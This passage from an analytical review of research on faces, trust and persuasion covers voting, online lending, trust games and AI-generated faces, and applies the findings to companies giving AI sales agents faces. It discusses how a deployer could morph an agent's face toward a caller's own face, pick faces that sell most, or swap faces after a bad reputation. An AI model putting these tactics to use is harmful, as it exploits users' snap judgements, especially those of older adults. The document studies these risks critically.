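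The results for governors fit the second account well. Among the least informed quarter of respondents, when 10 percentage points more of the students found a candidate the more competent-looking, that candidate got 1.1 points more of the vote from light television viewers and 3.2 points more from heavy viewers. In the next quarter up in political knowledge, heavy viewing made no such difference. In Senate races, the corresponding figures for the least informed were 4 and 5.5 points.

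Lenz and Lawson also controlled for how competitive each race was, using expert forecasts from June 2005, before most candidates would have committed to running. They allowed the effect of competitiveness to differ between kinds of voter. The extra effect of television on uninformed voters fell by about a fifth for governors and a quarter for senators, but it did not disappear. It also remained after similar checks for campaign spending, which matter because people who watch a lot of television see more campaign advertising as well as more of the candidates' faces.

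The people surveyed chose how much television to watch, so heavy viewers may differ from light ones in ways the survey didn't measure. Still, party recruitment alone seems unlikely to produce this pattern.

Among uninformed heavy viewers, the candidate for governor with the best-rated looks would get about 20 points more of the vote than the one with the worst. If people at every level of knowledge watch similar amounts of television, this group is only about an eighth of respondents. The effect would then add about 2.5 points to the overall result, and only for the widest gap in looks. That is roughly in line with the modest estimates of Atkinson and colleagues, although the two teams measured faces on different scales.

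Randomly assigning some voters a ballot with photographs would be a stronger test than any statistical control, because the parties' choice of candidates is the same for both groups and can't explain a difference between them. In *Face Value*, Ahler, Citrin and colleagues (2016) used experiments with photographs on ballots and concluded that appearance does influence electoral choice. This makes it hard to argue that the parties' choice of candidates explains all of the raw correlation between appearance and votes, though it may well explain much of it.

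### Candidates who look like the voter

In *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*, Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008) changed the candidate's face to suit each viewer, which is closer to what a deployer could do. In three studies over three years, they blended photographs of more than 1,000 American voters with photographs of politicians. The voters then evaluated the candidates without knowing that their own features were in the picture.

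Blending software, often called morphing software, first matches up landmarks on the two faces, such as the corners of the eyes. It then places each landmark somewhere between its two original positions and mixes the colours in the same way:

blended face = *w* × voter's face + (1 − *w*) × candidate's face

Here *w* is the voter's share of the picture, which shows only the candidate when *w* is 0 and only the voter when *w* is 1. A small share shifts every feature slightly towards the voter's but leaves the candidate recognisable. Oosterhof and Todorov used the same kind of sum to make a face look more trustworthy, but here the direction of the shift differs for each viewer.

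Bailenson and Iyengar's university, Stanford, reported that nobody swayed by a blended photograph could tell that it was a blend. This matters because people who notice a resemblance might well discount it. In follow-up tests, people reacted badly when they learned how the researchers had used their pictures.

The largest effect came from the Florida governor's race between Charlie Crist and Jim Davis. Good Authority's *Do voters choose candidates who look like them* reports that, on a scale from about −4 (strongly for Crist) to +4 (strongly for Davis), voters averaged −0.60 if their face was blended with Crist's and 0.37 if it was blended with Davis's. Bailenson and colleagues call this "an extremely large effect", while Good Authority calls it moderate.

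"Moderate" seems the better word. The scale subtracts one standardised score from another, so if people who liked one candidate did not also tend to like the other, the gap of 0.97 is between half and 70% of a standard deviation. The gap is also between two opposite treatments. If each blend helped its candidate equally, blending a voter's face with one candidate's and leaving the other candidate's alone would move opinion by about half as much.

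The effect depended heavily on how well known the candidate was. The third study used possible contenders for the 2008 presidential election, some famous, like Hillary Clinton, and some much less known, like Evan Bayh. When the researchers pooled their experiments, resemblance made no difference to opinions of Clinton, George W. Bush, John Kerry or the other well-known figures. In the Bush–Kerry study, resemblance seemed to affect only independents and people weakly attached to a party. In both that study and the third, agreement on party and policy counted for more than resemblance. Bailenson and colleagues say that voters rely partly on facial similarity "even in high-profile elections", but their pooled result gives that claim only limited support.

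These experiments tell us more about a personalised avatar than the election correlations do. The researchers chose what the face looked like, so the difference in opinion must come from the picture. They also changed it for each viewer, which a candidate with one face and one campaign poster can't do. The effect was strongest for unfamiliar candidates, and a new agent's face is unfamiliar to everyone. A company that runs video calls may also have the image of the user's face that it needs for the blend, since the caller's camera is often on. A ban on faces that resemble the user would target this practice.

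The comparison is imperfect because the voters looked at a still photograph and gave an opinion, and no candidate talked to them or asked them for money. Resemblance is also different from a trustworthy look, though either may make a stranger seem more appealing.

In 2008 time and money were obstacles. Bailenson estimated that each blend took 15 minutes and $20, and imagined 2,000 people in a room making one for every citizen of a swing state such as Ohio in three weeks. This was optimistic. Working eight hours a day without a day off, they would have made about 1.3 million, and Ohio had more than 11 million people. Tavus can now build a talking face from a single image, so the work would no longer take a room full of people.

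Good Authority objects that both parties could use the trick, in which case the effects would probably cancel out. That is plausible for an election, where the voter chooses between two candidates and each can answer the other's leaflet. It is less reassuring for a sales call, where the caller sees one face at a time and usually chooses between buying the supplement and keeping the money, with no rival face to offset the seller's.

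### How much else the voter knows

Faces seem to influence votes less as people learn other things about the candidates. In 2005, Todorov's team asked one group of participants whom they would vote for from photographs alone, and another group how competent the candidates looked. Looking competent correlated at .83 with these hypothetical votes, but at .56 with the real votes, which were cast by people who knew the candidates' parties and had lived through a campaign.

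Real elections in which voters know almost nothing about the candidates are at the other end of the range. Lenz and Lawson cite a study by Banducci and colleagues (2008) of elections to the boards of British neighbourhood renewal schemes. The contests were non-partisan and attracted little attention, and the ballots carried photographs of the candidates. The candidates who looked best to outside raters had close to a 90% chance of winning, compared with 10% for their least appealing rivals. Voters had no party labels to guide them, and parties had little opportunity to place their best-looking candidates in the easiest races. However, better candidates may have supplied better photographs, so looks may not explain the whole gap.

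Voters who know little about a candidate may also rely on the candidate's face. LSE's *Right wing politicians look more alike than those on the left* (2021) describes research in which face-recognition software scored how closely legislators in the same party resembled one another. Poorly informed voters appear to use resemblance to sitting politicians as a cue. This may be reasonable with human candidates, if parties really do select people who look alike. But a deployer could give an AI agent the typical look of a family doctor even if the agent has no medical training.

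Speech can override impressions from the face, at least in some circumstances. Ballew and Todorov describe an experiment by Benjamin and Shapiro, who showed people ten-second clips of debates between candidates for governor and asked them to predict the winner. Viewers did better than chance with the sound off or muffled but not with it on, apparently because they then relied on their guesses about the candidates' parties and policies. This is only indirect evidence about persuasion, since the viewers were predicting a winner rather than choosing whom to support. But it suggests that studies using photographs may overstate how much a face matters once the person speaks.

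Someone calling an unfamiliar supplement company starts out much like the British voter who knows none of the candidates on the ballot. The studies of voting give good reason to think that the agent's face could matter at that point, especially if the caller has no strong view about the product. But voters also hear from the rival candidate, journalists and their neighbours, and this outside information probably dilutes the first impression. Unless callers look elsewhere, nearly everything they learn about the supplement comes from the agent, whose face and words the company controls.

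## Faces in lending and investment decisions

Lenders on the American website Prosper.com decided whether to lend money to strangers, and could see a borrower's photograph alongside a credit grade, income and debts. The site also recorded which borrowers stopped paying, so researchers can check whether looking trustworthy helped borrowers get loans and whether it predicted repayment.

Duarte, Siegel and Young (2012) found in *Trust and Credit* that borrowers on the lending site Prosper were more likely to get loans if they looked more trustworthy. Borrowers stated how much money they wanted and the highest interest rate they would pay. Lenders offered parts of the sum, in steps of $50, and the loan went ahead only if the offers covered all of it.

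In the April 2009 draft used here, Duarte and colleagues studied 6,821 loan requests and 3,291 completed loans. They recruited raters through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Working only from the borrower's photograph, 25 raters scored each person's trustworthiness from 1 to 5 and estimated the chance that he or she would repay $100. The researchers combined the two answers and counted roughly the top third of requests as trustworthy-looking. They compared these with the rest, controlling for the borrower's credit history, income, education, age, sex, ethnicity and attractiveness, and for the terms of the loan.

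Trustworthy-looking borrowers received about five more bids than similar borrowers, against an average of 21. They could also offer 1.82 percentage points less interest and still have the same chance of getting the loan. In the researchers' model, an extra percentage point of interest raised the chance of success by only about 0.57 points, so a trustworthy look was worth about one point (1.82 × 0.57), equivalent to raising the average success rate from 11% to 12%. Without any controls, the difference in success rates was four points, so most of the raw gap came from other advantages these borrowers had.

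Lenders had some basis for relying on the photographs. Trustworthy-looking borrowers had better credit grades and were about a third less likely to default in any given month. The difference in default rates was similar after Duarte and colleagues controlled for credit history and the other factors.

This seems to conflict with the trust games, where faces predicted conduct barely or not at all. One explanation is that the Prosper photographs showed much more than faces. Borrowers chose their own pictures, over a third of the requests included a photograph showing a child, and 17% showed a couple. Duarte and colleagues suggest that people with "a lot to lose" may show it in how they dress. A pressed shirt or a family in front of a house may well indicate a steady income, even if the shape of the borrower's face does not.

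Another explanation is that an average of 25 opinions is more accurate than one lender's opinion, because individual quirks cancel out. *What's in a Face?* describes an experiment in which people decided whether to approve loans, using records of real cash loans with known outcomes. A machine-learning algorithm could predict repayment from the borrowers' faces, but the participants made no better decisions when they saw the faces, because they had biases and relied on the pictures too much.

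### Beauty, smiles and everything else in the picture

Ravina (2007) studied the same website. The 2012 draft of that paper, *Love & Loans*, reports that beautiful applicants were 1.59 percentage points more likely to get a loan than average-looking applicants with similar finances, and that those who got one paid about 0.6 percentage points less interest. Looking trustworthy made no significant difference. Duarte and colleagues, by contrast, found that attractiveness no longer helped a borrower get a loan once they accounted for trustworthiness.

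The two results conflict less than they appear to. Ratings of a face's good qualities overlap, so the effect a statistical model assigns to each depends on which others the researcher includes. Ravina's model also included how creditworthy the applicant looked. Jaeger, Sleegers and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of facial attractiveness and trustworthiness in online peer-to-peer markets*, point out that this rating overlapped so heavily with how trustworthy the applicant looked that the lack of a separate effect for trustworthiness is unsurprising. Sample size may also have contributed, since an early version of Ravina's paper used photographs from only 762 requests and 161 loans. Ravina notes that Duarte and colleagues covered a longer period, during which Prosper changed its rules.

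The two studies agree fairly well on the size of the effect. Looking trustworthy or beautiful raised the chance of getting a loan by between 1 and 1.6 percentage points. Ravina also estimates that an average-looking applicant would have to offer 7.54 percentage points more interest to have the same chance of a loan as a beautiful one. This is four times the figure from Duarte and colleagues, although the effect on the chance of a loan is only about one and a half times as large. The interest figures differ more because lenders in Ravina's model responded less to interest, so the chance of getting a loan is the better figure to compare.

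Ravina's findings on repayment changed between versions. In the 2012 draft, beautiful borrowers defaulted about as often as average-looking ones. According to the abstract of the 2025 version, they default more often. Both results suggest that lenders were too generous to them. Lenders with more experience on the site were less likely to lend to beautiful applicants, so people may learn to discount looks when they can see how their loans turn out. Beauty doesn't always help. *When can a photo increase credit?* (Gonzalez and Komarova Loureiro, 2014) found in an experiment that the advantage depended on the characteristics of the lender and the borrower. Fordham University's *When Beauty Doesn't Pay* summarizes the result as average-looking people finishing first.

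Research on Airbnb, where people rent out their homes, has also produced conflicting results. Ert, Fleischer and Magen (2016), in *Trust and reputation in the sharing economy*, found that among 175 listings in Stockholm, hosts who looked more trustworthy charged more for similar apartments, while attractiveness made no difference to price. Jaeger and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1,020 listings in New York, after publicly registering their plan. They found that hosts who were one standard deviation more attractive charged 2.78% more, but looking trustworthy made no difference. By comparison, hosts charged 5.26% more for a review score one standard deviation better and 15.66% more for an extra bedroom.

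Jaeger and colleagues also used software to score how broadly each host was smiling. Hosts with bigger smiles looked more trustworthy (a correlation of .47) and charged more. With smiling, age and race held constant, hosts who looked more trustworthy charged slightly less. A study that finds a benefit from a trustworthy face without measuring smiles may therefore have found a benefit from smiling. In the New York data, unattractive hosts charged 6.8% less than average-looking hosts, while the most attractive hosts charged about the same as average-looking ones. Trustworthiness ratings were similarly lopsided, with changes that made a face look worse having more effect than changes that made it look better.

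Airbnb prices are indirect evidence because hosts set them, and an attractive host may ask for more. The New York sample also included only hosts with at least five reviews, which guests could read. The photograph might matter more for a new host.

*Smiles in Profiles* (Athey, Karlan and colleagues, 2022) studied Kiva, a non-profit site where people lend small sums to borrowers, often strangers. The researchers used generative AI to make versions of the same profile picture with one feature changed, so that they could separate the effect of a smile from that of the person smiling. Participants then chose between pairs of borrowers. In one of the two experiments, the researchers also gave $10 per participant to a real borrower so that the choices had consequences. A smile clearly raised the chance that participants would choose a borrower. Glasses lowered it, even though people tend to think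 wearers are more intelligent.

Smiles and similar features did not improve predictions of who would repay, but they correlated with how trustworthy and dominant the borrowers looked, as rated by a model trained on human judgements. The lenders were apparently responding to an impression that had no financial value.

Athey and colleagues also warn about automatic ranking. If Kiva trained a recommendation system on past funding and borrowers' pictures, the system would probably rank smiling borrowers higher, even if nobody had decided that smiles should count. Similarly, the supplement company could set its software to keep whichever face sells most, and end up with one that exploits callers' snap judgements even though nobody there had thought about trustworthiness.

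### Computer-made faces in a trust game

Studies that use photographs of real borrowers and hosts leave too many possible explanations for their results. In *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games*, Rezlescu, Duchaine and colleagues (2012) ruled out most of these by using computer-generated faces without hair, clothing or blemishes. They used Oosterhof and Todorov's model to make two versions of each of 20 faces, one shifted three standard deviations towards the trustworthy end and the other three towards the untrustworthy end.

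In their first study, participants played 40 rounds of a trust game. In each round they could send any part of 100 virtual pounds to a partner whose face appeared on the screen, and the experimenters would triple the amount sent. The partners did not exist. To convince participants that they were playing with real people, the researchers photographed each participant, turned the picture into a similar computer-made face and pretended to upload it for the other players. They also staged a delay while everyone "joined", during which the experimenter complained about running such a large study. When interviewed afterwards, all the participants believed they had played with real people.

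Participants sent an average of 61.91 virtual pounds to the trustworthy versions, 42% more than the 43.69 they sent to the untrustworthy ones. Thirteen of the 15 people in the analysis favoured the trustworthy faces. The sample is small, though, and the reported test result implies that the true gap could plausibly be from about 7 to 29 virtual pounds.

Each round was worth only about 10 pence in real money, so participants might not have taken their decisions seriously. In another study, Rezlescu and colleagues gave 20 new participants £5 to invest in each round and paid them the result of one round picked at random. They also showed each participant only one version of each face and corrected the gaze in the pictures, because some trustworthy faces had been looking slightly upwards and some untrustworthy ones slightly downwards. Participants invested 40% more in the trustworthy faces than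 in the untrustworthy ones (£2.80 versus £2.00).

This sample was also small, but the direction of the effect is fairly certain because senders in the Swiss trust game also favoured partners who looked trustworthy. The size of the effect is less certain, and the 42% figure compares two extremes.

Even these plain faces may have worked partly by seeming to smile. In a follow-up test, people rated them from 1 (angry) to 7 (happy), giving the trustworthy versions an average of 5.9 and the untrustworthy ones 3.6. Rezlescu and colleagues reply that asking about emotion led people to see it, and that people judge faces this close to the middle of the model to be neutral when they can choose that answer. The dispute hardly matters to someone choosing an agent's face, because a permanent slight smile is as easy to generate as a particular brow.

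More importantly, the participants believed that each face was a processed photograph of a real student who would decide how much money to return. These experiments show that people will trust an obviously computer-drawn face, but they do not show that people will trust a face they know belongs to nobody.

### The face against the record

Rezlescu and colleagues then tested how people invest when they also know how a partner has behaved. Fifty-two participants saw a grid of nine blue squares next to every face. Each square stood for one past round, and a darker blue meant the partner had returned more. Partners with good records had mostly dark grids, and those with bad records had mostly pale ones. The researchers used colours instead of numbers so that participants could not work out a simple rule for investing.

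Partners with good records attracted 67.39 virtual pounds on average, and partners with bad records 20.65. Trustworthy faces attracted 45.2 and untrustworthy ones 42.4. The two gaps are easy to compare:

record: 67.39 − 20.65 = 46.74

face: 45.2 − 42.4 = 2.8

The record therefore mattered about 17 times as much as the face. The exact ratio is uncertain because the face gap could plausibly be anything from about 0.5 to 5 virtual pounds, but even at the top of that range the record mattered nine times as much. The record had the larger effect even though the researchers picked grids that volunteers had rated as moderately good or bad, and faces that were far apart on the model's scale.

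When participants had only the face to judge by, the gap between faces was 18.22 virtual pounds. Adding the record reduced that gap by about 85%. This fits the pattern in the election studies, where looks seemed to matter most among people who knew little else. The evidence here is stronger because the researchers controlled what each participant knew.

The remaining 2.8 is odd because the grid showed what the partner had done in this game, and the face had no bearing on that. The face also seemed to help partners with good and bad records by similar amounts, though a study of this size can't rule out a difference. If it added the same 2.8 to both, the gain was about 4% for a partner with a good record and 14% for one with a bad record. A dishonest seller would then gain proportionally more from a pleasant face than an honest one would.

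In some rounds participants saw the record without a face. A trustworthy face raised investment by 1.57 virtual pounds over this baseline and an untrustworthy face lowered it by 1.83, so having no face was roughly neutral. Jaeger and Efendić ran three experiments with 380 people in total, which suggest that customers on real platforms, by contrast, distrust and avoid hosts who don't show a photograph. They also found that drivers on a ride-sharing site charged more if they had a photograph. The likely reason for the difference is that a host who leaves out the picture seems to be hiding something, while participants in the trust game knew that the experimenters had left it out. An AI agent without a face would seem suspicious only if customers had come to expect one.

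### Why a cue has to be hard to fake

Rezlescu and colleagues removed hair, clothes and obvious expressions because anyone can change them. They argue, from economic theory, that a sign of honesty is informative only if dishonest people find it hard to copy. If faces contain any reliable sign of honesty, it should therefore be in features like the shape of the skull, which hardly anyone can change without surgery.

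Suppose there are 100 sellers, half of them honest, and that 30 of the honest ones and 20 of the dishonest ones were born with an open-looking face. A buyer who picks a seller with that face has a 60% chance of getting an honest one, compared with 50% when picking at random. If copying the face is free and all the dishonest sellers do it, 80 sellers have the face but only 30 of them are honest. The buyer's chance falls to 37.5%, which is worse than picking at random. If the remaining honest sellers copy it too, every seller has the face, so it no longer helps the buyer and the chance returns to 50%.

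A feature that is hard to fake isn't necessarily informative. Shoe size is hard to fake, but it doesn't help a lender predict who will repay a loan. Rezlescu and colleagues don't claim that the shape of a face reveals character, only that a reliable cue would have to be similarly hard to fake.

A person could look more trustworthy in a photograph by standing farther from the camera. Bryan, Perona and Adolphs (2012), in *Perspective Distortion from Interpersonal Distance Is an Implicit Visual Cue*, photographed 18 people from close up and from farther away at the same moment. A close camera makes the nose look larger and the ears smaller. The researchers scaled the pictures so that the eyes were equally far apart, and participants in a trust game invested more in the faces photographed from farther away. In another experiment, they produced the same effect by warping the pictures on a computer.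 The differences were modest, at about 0.3 to 0.4 of a standard deviation, but none of the participants in either trust game noticed what the researchers had changed.

The deployer of an AI agent can change its facial structure as easily as its clothes, so by the argument of Rezlescu and colleagues, no part of its face can be evidence of honesty.

### When people deal with the same partner again

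A single round of a trust game resembles a one-off sale. But an AI companion or financial adviser talks to the same user many times, and the user can see how it behaves.

Van 't Wout and Sanfey (2008) found that people invest more in partners who look trustworthy, although their photographs also varied in hair, glasses and direction of gaze. Rezlescu and colleagues report that a later team, which included both researchers, had participants play 15 rounds with each partner. Over the whole game, looking trustworthy no longer made a significant difference on its own. It did not help partners who cheated, but among those who returned money, the ones who looked trustworthy still received more, apparently because participants gave their good behaviour more weight.

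*Trust or Distrust* (Zhou, Hu and Wang, 2023) tested facial expressions instead of facial structure. Fifty-nine Chinese students played 16 rounds with each of four simulated partners, then another 16 with the same four. Two partners always returned at least what the student had invested, and two returned half or less. In one version of the game, the students saw no faces in the first half, and by the end of it they had good reason to know which partners were honest. The researchers then gave one honest partner a happy face and the other an angry face, and did the same with the dishonest pair.

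The faces made almost no difference. Average investment in the honest partner with the happy face rose from 7.54 to 7.95 out of 10, and in the honest partner with the angry face from 7.50 to 8.01. Investment in the dishonest partners fell from about 3.2 to about 1.5, whichever face they had. In the other version of the game, one partner had a happy face and was honest at first, but began to cheat after the picture had disappeared, and the students cut their investment from 8.40 to 1.85. Zhou and colleagues conclude that when a partner's face and behaviour conflict, people go by the behaviour.

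The students had unusually good conditions for learning. After each round they could see what the partner had returned, and each partner behaved consistently within each half of the game. The supplement company's callers lack these conditions. Joint pain comes and goes by itself, so a buyer can't easily tell whether the pills worked, and many will buy only once. Unlike the partners in these games, the company can also give its agent a new face if the agent gets a bad reputation, and callers who had learned to distrust the old face would think they were meeting a stranger.

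## How generated faces come to look trustworthy

A company can use software to generate a face for its agent. People tend to rate generated faces as slightly more trustworthy than photographs of real people, even when nobody has tried to make them look trustworthy.

The first strong evidence came from faces made by a GAN, or generative adversarial network. One half of a GAN generates faces and the other half classifies images as generated faces or real photographs. Training continues until the second half can no longer tell them apart. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) made 400 faces with a GAN called StyleGAN2 and matched each one with a photograph of a real person of similar age, race, gender and overall appearance. They showed 315 people 128 of the faces, one at a time, and asked which were real. The answers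 were right 48.2% of the time, about what guessing would give. Another 219 people first learned which flaws to look for and got feedback after every face, but they were right only 59% of the time.

A third group of 223 people rated the faces for trustworthiness from 1 to 7. In *Synthetic Faces Are More Trustworthy Than Real Faces* (2022), Nightingale and Farid report that the generated faces averaged 4.82 and the real ones 4.48. Nightingale says in Scientific American's *Humans Find AI-Generated Faces More Trustworthy Than the Real Thing* that they had expected the opposite.

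Nightingale and Farid report the 0.34-point difference as 7.7%, but the percentage depends on where the scale starts. On a scale from 0 to 6, the same difference would be about 10%. Women's faces in the same data scored 0.58 points higher than men's, so a deployer would have raised the trustworthiness rating more by choosing a woman's face than by choosing a generated one.

### Newer faces, higher ratings

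Much of today's image software uses diffusion models, which make a picture by removing random noise step by step. McGuire and four colleagues, including Nightingale and Farid, tested faces from one of these models in *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy* (2026). They first asked 169 people to sort 96 faces into real and generated, and 58.4% of the answers were right. The diffusion faces looked less real to them than the GAN faces. A new group then rated faces for trustworthiness, again from 1 to 7. The averages below come from Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*.

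| Kind of face | Average trust rating | Points above real faces | Percentage above real faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 4.03 | – | – |
| GAN | 4.36 | 0.33 | 8% |
| Diffusion | 4.70 | 0.67 | 17% |

The diffusion faces' advantage was about 11% of the scale's six-point range. Jaeger's team raised ratings by 0.36 points when they deliberately made real faces look more trustworthy. The GAN faces had an advantage of about that size without anyone aiming for it, and the diffusion faces' advantage was nearly twice as large.

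The real and GAN pictures came from the collection Nightingale and Farid used in 2022, so the new study confirms the old result for those pictures but does not extend it to other GAN faces. The gap between the two kinds hardly changed, from 0.34 to 0.33 points, but both averages fell by about 0.45 points, which is more than the gap. The new raters may have given lower scores in general, or the diffusion faces may have made the others seem less trustworthy by comparison. *Time, space and feature similarity determine attractive and repulsive serial biases* (2026) describes how a face's trust rating shifts with the faces people see before and around it. The gap between two kinds of face in one study is therefore more informative than either kind's score.

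Ratings of still pictures leave out most of what happens on a sales call. The raters had nothing to lose, and the faces did not move, speak or ask for anything. The instructions in the 2022 study described the task only as judging how trustworthy faces look, so raters had little reason to suspect that half of the faces were generated. They may have been trusting what they took to be real people, which is different from trusting an agent they know is an AI.

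The advantage of generated faces may also depend on what people are asked. *The effects of facial appearance on measures of generalized trust* reports on a questionnaire that uses faces to measure how far people trust strangers. The researchers tried five sets of faces, one of them AI-generated. Scores were roughly the same for every set except one chosen to look untrustworthy, which got lower scores.

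### The averageness explanation

Nightingale and Farid suggested that people trust generated faces because the faces are average, meaning close to the mean face of their group. Faces near the mean tend to feel familiar, and people tend to trust what feels familiar.

There is a technical reason to expect GAN faces to be average. A GAN turns a list of random numbers into a face, and many users apply a setting called truncation, which pulls each number towards its average before the face is drawn:

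number used = average + *ψ* × (number drawn − average)

When *ψ* is 1, nothing changes, and when it is 0.5, every number moves halfway to the average. Lower values of *ψ* give cleaner pictures with less variety.

Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, tested the explanation on the collection of 1,200 faces from which McGuire and colleagues had drawn, with 400 each of real, GAN and diffusion faces. Software marked 478 landmarks on each face. The researchers centred, resized and rotated the faces so that they lined up, then sorted them into eight groups by gender and race (Black, East Asian, South Asian and white). In each group they averaged the landmarks of the 50 real faces to get a mean face, and measured how far every face was from the mean of its own group:

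distance = √(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*₄₇₈²)

Here *d*₁ is how far the first landmark lies from its place on the mean face, *d*₂ is the same for the second, and so on. If only two landmarks were out of place, one by 0.03 and the other by 0.04, the distance would be 0.05. A smaller distance means a more average face.

The real faces were on average 0.053 from their mean face, the GAN faces 0.046 and the diffusion faces 0.047. The generated faces were therefore more average than the real ones, as the explanation requires. But people trusted the diffusion faces clearly more than the GAN faces, even though the two were about equally average, so this kind of averageness can't explain that difference.

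Ivory and Nightingale then checked whether more average faces got higher trust ratings, separately for each of the eight groups and each kind of picture. They did in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and 13 showed no reliable link. Among real East Asian men, the more average faces were rated less trustworthy. The positive link was most common among GAN faces, where it appeared in five of the eight groups. It was strongest for GAN pictures of white women, where a face one standard deviation more average scored 0.66 points higher. Among diffusion faces, it appeared only for Black men, Black women and South Asian women. More average East Asian faces, real or generated, were not reliably rated more trustworthy.

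Each comparison used only 50 faces, so some of the 13 that found no link could have missed a weak one. With the eight groups pooled, each standard deviation of averageness was associated with a trustworthiness rating about 0.29 points higher for GAN faces and 0.17 points higher for diffusion faces. Generated faces were about half a standard deviation more average than real ones. As a rough estimate, averageness would therefore account for about 0.15 of the GAN faces' 0.33-point advantage and less than 0.1 of the diffusion faces' 0.67-point advantage. These shares may be too high, because the calculation assumes that averageness causes the higher ratings.

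The measure ignores skin, hair, clothing and background, so faces could be average in ways it misses. Truncation can't be the only reason generated faces are average. Ivory and Nightingale point out that diffusion models do not use it, yet faces from those models were almost as average as the GAN faces.

### Selection, smiles and stock photographs

In these studies, researchers removed generated faces with obvious flaws by hand, then compared the remaining ones with photographs of real people. This weakens any general claim about generators, but it makes little difference to the worry about agents, because a deployer would also discard malformed faces.

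Differences in smiling are another possible explanation. In the 2022 set, 65.5% of the real faces and 58.8% of the generated ones were smiling, according to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces say researchers*. This should have helped the real faces, since smiling faces tend to look more trustworthy, but the percentages don't distinguish faint smiles from broad ones. Ivory and Nightingale did not include expression in their model, so a friendlier look could still explain part of the diffusion faces' lead.

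The training data may explain more of it. The diffusion faces came from Adobe Firefly, which was trained on Adobe's stock photographs and openly licensed images. Stock photographers sell to advertisers and tend to show healthy, well-lit people who look approachable, so a model trained on their pictures will probably draw people in the same style. The real faces came from Flickr, where people post their own photographs. The standard version of StyleGAN2 was trained on that same Flickr collection, so stock photographs can't explain why GAN faces were rated more trustworthy than real ones, but they could explain why Firefly's faces were rated higher still. One could test this by training the same diffusion model on each collection and comparing how people rate the faces it generates.

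Generated faces may also be more attractive than real ones. Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, asked 54 people to rate the attractiveness of white faces from 1 to 7. The generated faces averaged 4.58 and the real ones 3.55. All the faces had neutral expressions, and the researchers turned the pictures grey and cropped out the hair, so the difference did not come from styling or open smiles. They did not ask about trust, but ratings of attractiveness and trustworthiness are strongly correlated, so the more attractive generated faces could easily seem somewhat more trustworthy too. The generated faces came from a commercial website where customers specify the face they want. They may not represent generated faces in general, but a deployer could buy faces like them.

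Attractiveness is too closely tied to skin, lighting and expression to count as a separate cause. No study has yet varied these features one at a time on the same generated faces, so the best guess for now is that several small advantages together make the faces look trustworthy.

### Looking real and looking trustworthy

People trusted the diffusion faces most, even though those faces looked less real than the GAN ones. McGuire suggests that people judge realism and trustworthiness by different psychological mechanisms. The two judgements are probably not fully separate, though. Dolan (2025) describes a study in which people saw only real photographs but called many of them fake, and how attractive and trustworthy the faces looked influenced those judgements.

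Smooth skin may partly explain why generated faces look trustworthy. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* that participants who said they paid more attention to smooth skin were better at telling generated faces from real ones. If smooth skin also makes a face more attractive, it could both help people recognize the face as generated and raise its trust rating.

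Some researchers argue that generated faces can look more real than real ones, an effect called AI hyperrealism. Miller and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, found that people judged white StyleGAN2 faces to be human more often than photographs of white people. Those who made the most mistakes were the most confident. When Miller's team reanalysed the 2022 data, they found the same effect for white faces but not for others.

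Ivory and colleagues found no hyperrealism in diffusion faces. They showed 20 real faces and 20 Firefly faces, for 2.75 seconds each, to 172 adults aged 18 to 30. Participants judged about 74% of the real faces to be real, compared with 43% of the generated ones. Their overall accuracy was about 65.5% for faces but only 54% for voices, and people who did well with faces were hardly any better than others with voices. Someone on a video call could therefore notice that the face is artificial and still think the voice is human.

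Participants in this study knew that some faces were generated, had just seen labelled examples, and had nothing else to attend to, so people on an ordinary call would probably be worse at spotting fakes. The study also used only 20 generated faces from one program, which is too few to show that hyperrealism disappeared with GANs. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) found that people could not tell generated pictures from photographs even when they already knew the face. Whether a generated face looks more real than a photograph seems to depend on the program, the pictures and the people judging them.

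Training people to spot generated faces has had mixed results. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Faces Fool Most People, But Photo Training Improves Detection* (2025) describes a study in which people with typical abilities identified 51% of generated faces after a short training session, while "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, identified 64%. Macdonald reports in *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* (2026) that training on the right visual cues nearly doubled accuracy.

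Better detection would help people who might mistake an agent for a human. It would not necessarily make them trust the face less, since McGuire and colleagues' participants gave their highest trust ratings to faces that looked less real than the GAN ones. Detection would not help a customer who already knows that the agent is an AI, and whether a label on the picture lowers trust is a separate question.

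### Older adults

The Xiaohai videos targeted older women, and older adults seem to judge artificial faces differently from younger adults. *When fakes feel real* (Washburn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 people aged 18 to 37 with 86 people aged 60 to 89. Participants lay in a brain scanner and rated how likely each face was to be real, from 0 to 10. Younger adults rated GAN faces 0.25 points more real than photographs, and older adults rated them 1.11 points more real. The two groups rated real photographs almost the same, so the difference came from how older adults rated the generated faces.

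Washburn and colleagues turned truncation off by setting *ψ* to 1, so hyperrealism does not depend on it. They also picked the best pictures by hand from a much larger pool, which may have contributed to the hyperrealism. They measured only how real the faces looked, not how much people trusted them.

Alberts and Castel (2025), in *Associative Memory and Trustworthiness of Artificial Faces in Young and Older Adults*, did measure trust, but with older technology. They used photographs of real people and artificial faces made with FaceGen, the program behind Oosterhof and Todorov's model. Ninety-six students (average age 20) and 96 older adults (average age 69) rated how honest the faces looked from 0 to 10. The students gave the real faces 4.97 and the artificial ones 3.83. The older adults gave them 5.39 and 5.14, a difference that could be due to chance.

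The students rated artificial faces more than a point lower than real ones, while the older adults rated the two almost the same. This difference may not hold for modern generated faces, which look far more like photographs and which younger raters in other studies trusted more than real ones. The older adults did respond to evidence, and both age groups lowered their ratings of people who the researchers said had committed a scam.

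The two studies give some reason to think that an artificial appearance increases wariness less in older people than in younger people. Neither involved a conversation or a purchase, so they don't show whether an agent's face would lead a 70-year-old to buy more than a 30-year-old would.

### Choosing and editing a face for trust

The GAN and diffusion faces were rated more trustworthy even though nobody had asked the software for a trustworthy face. These ratings therefore don't show how trustworthy a deployer could make a face look by trying.

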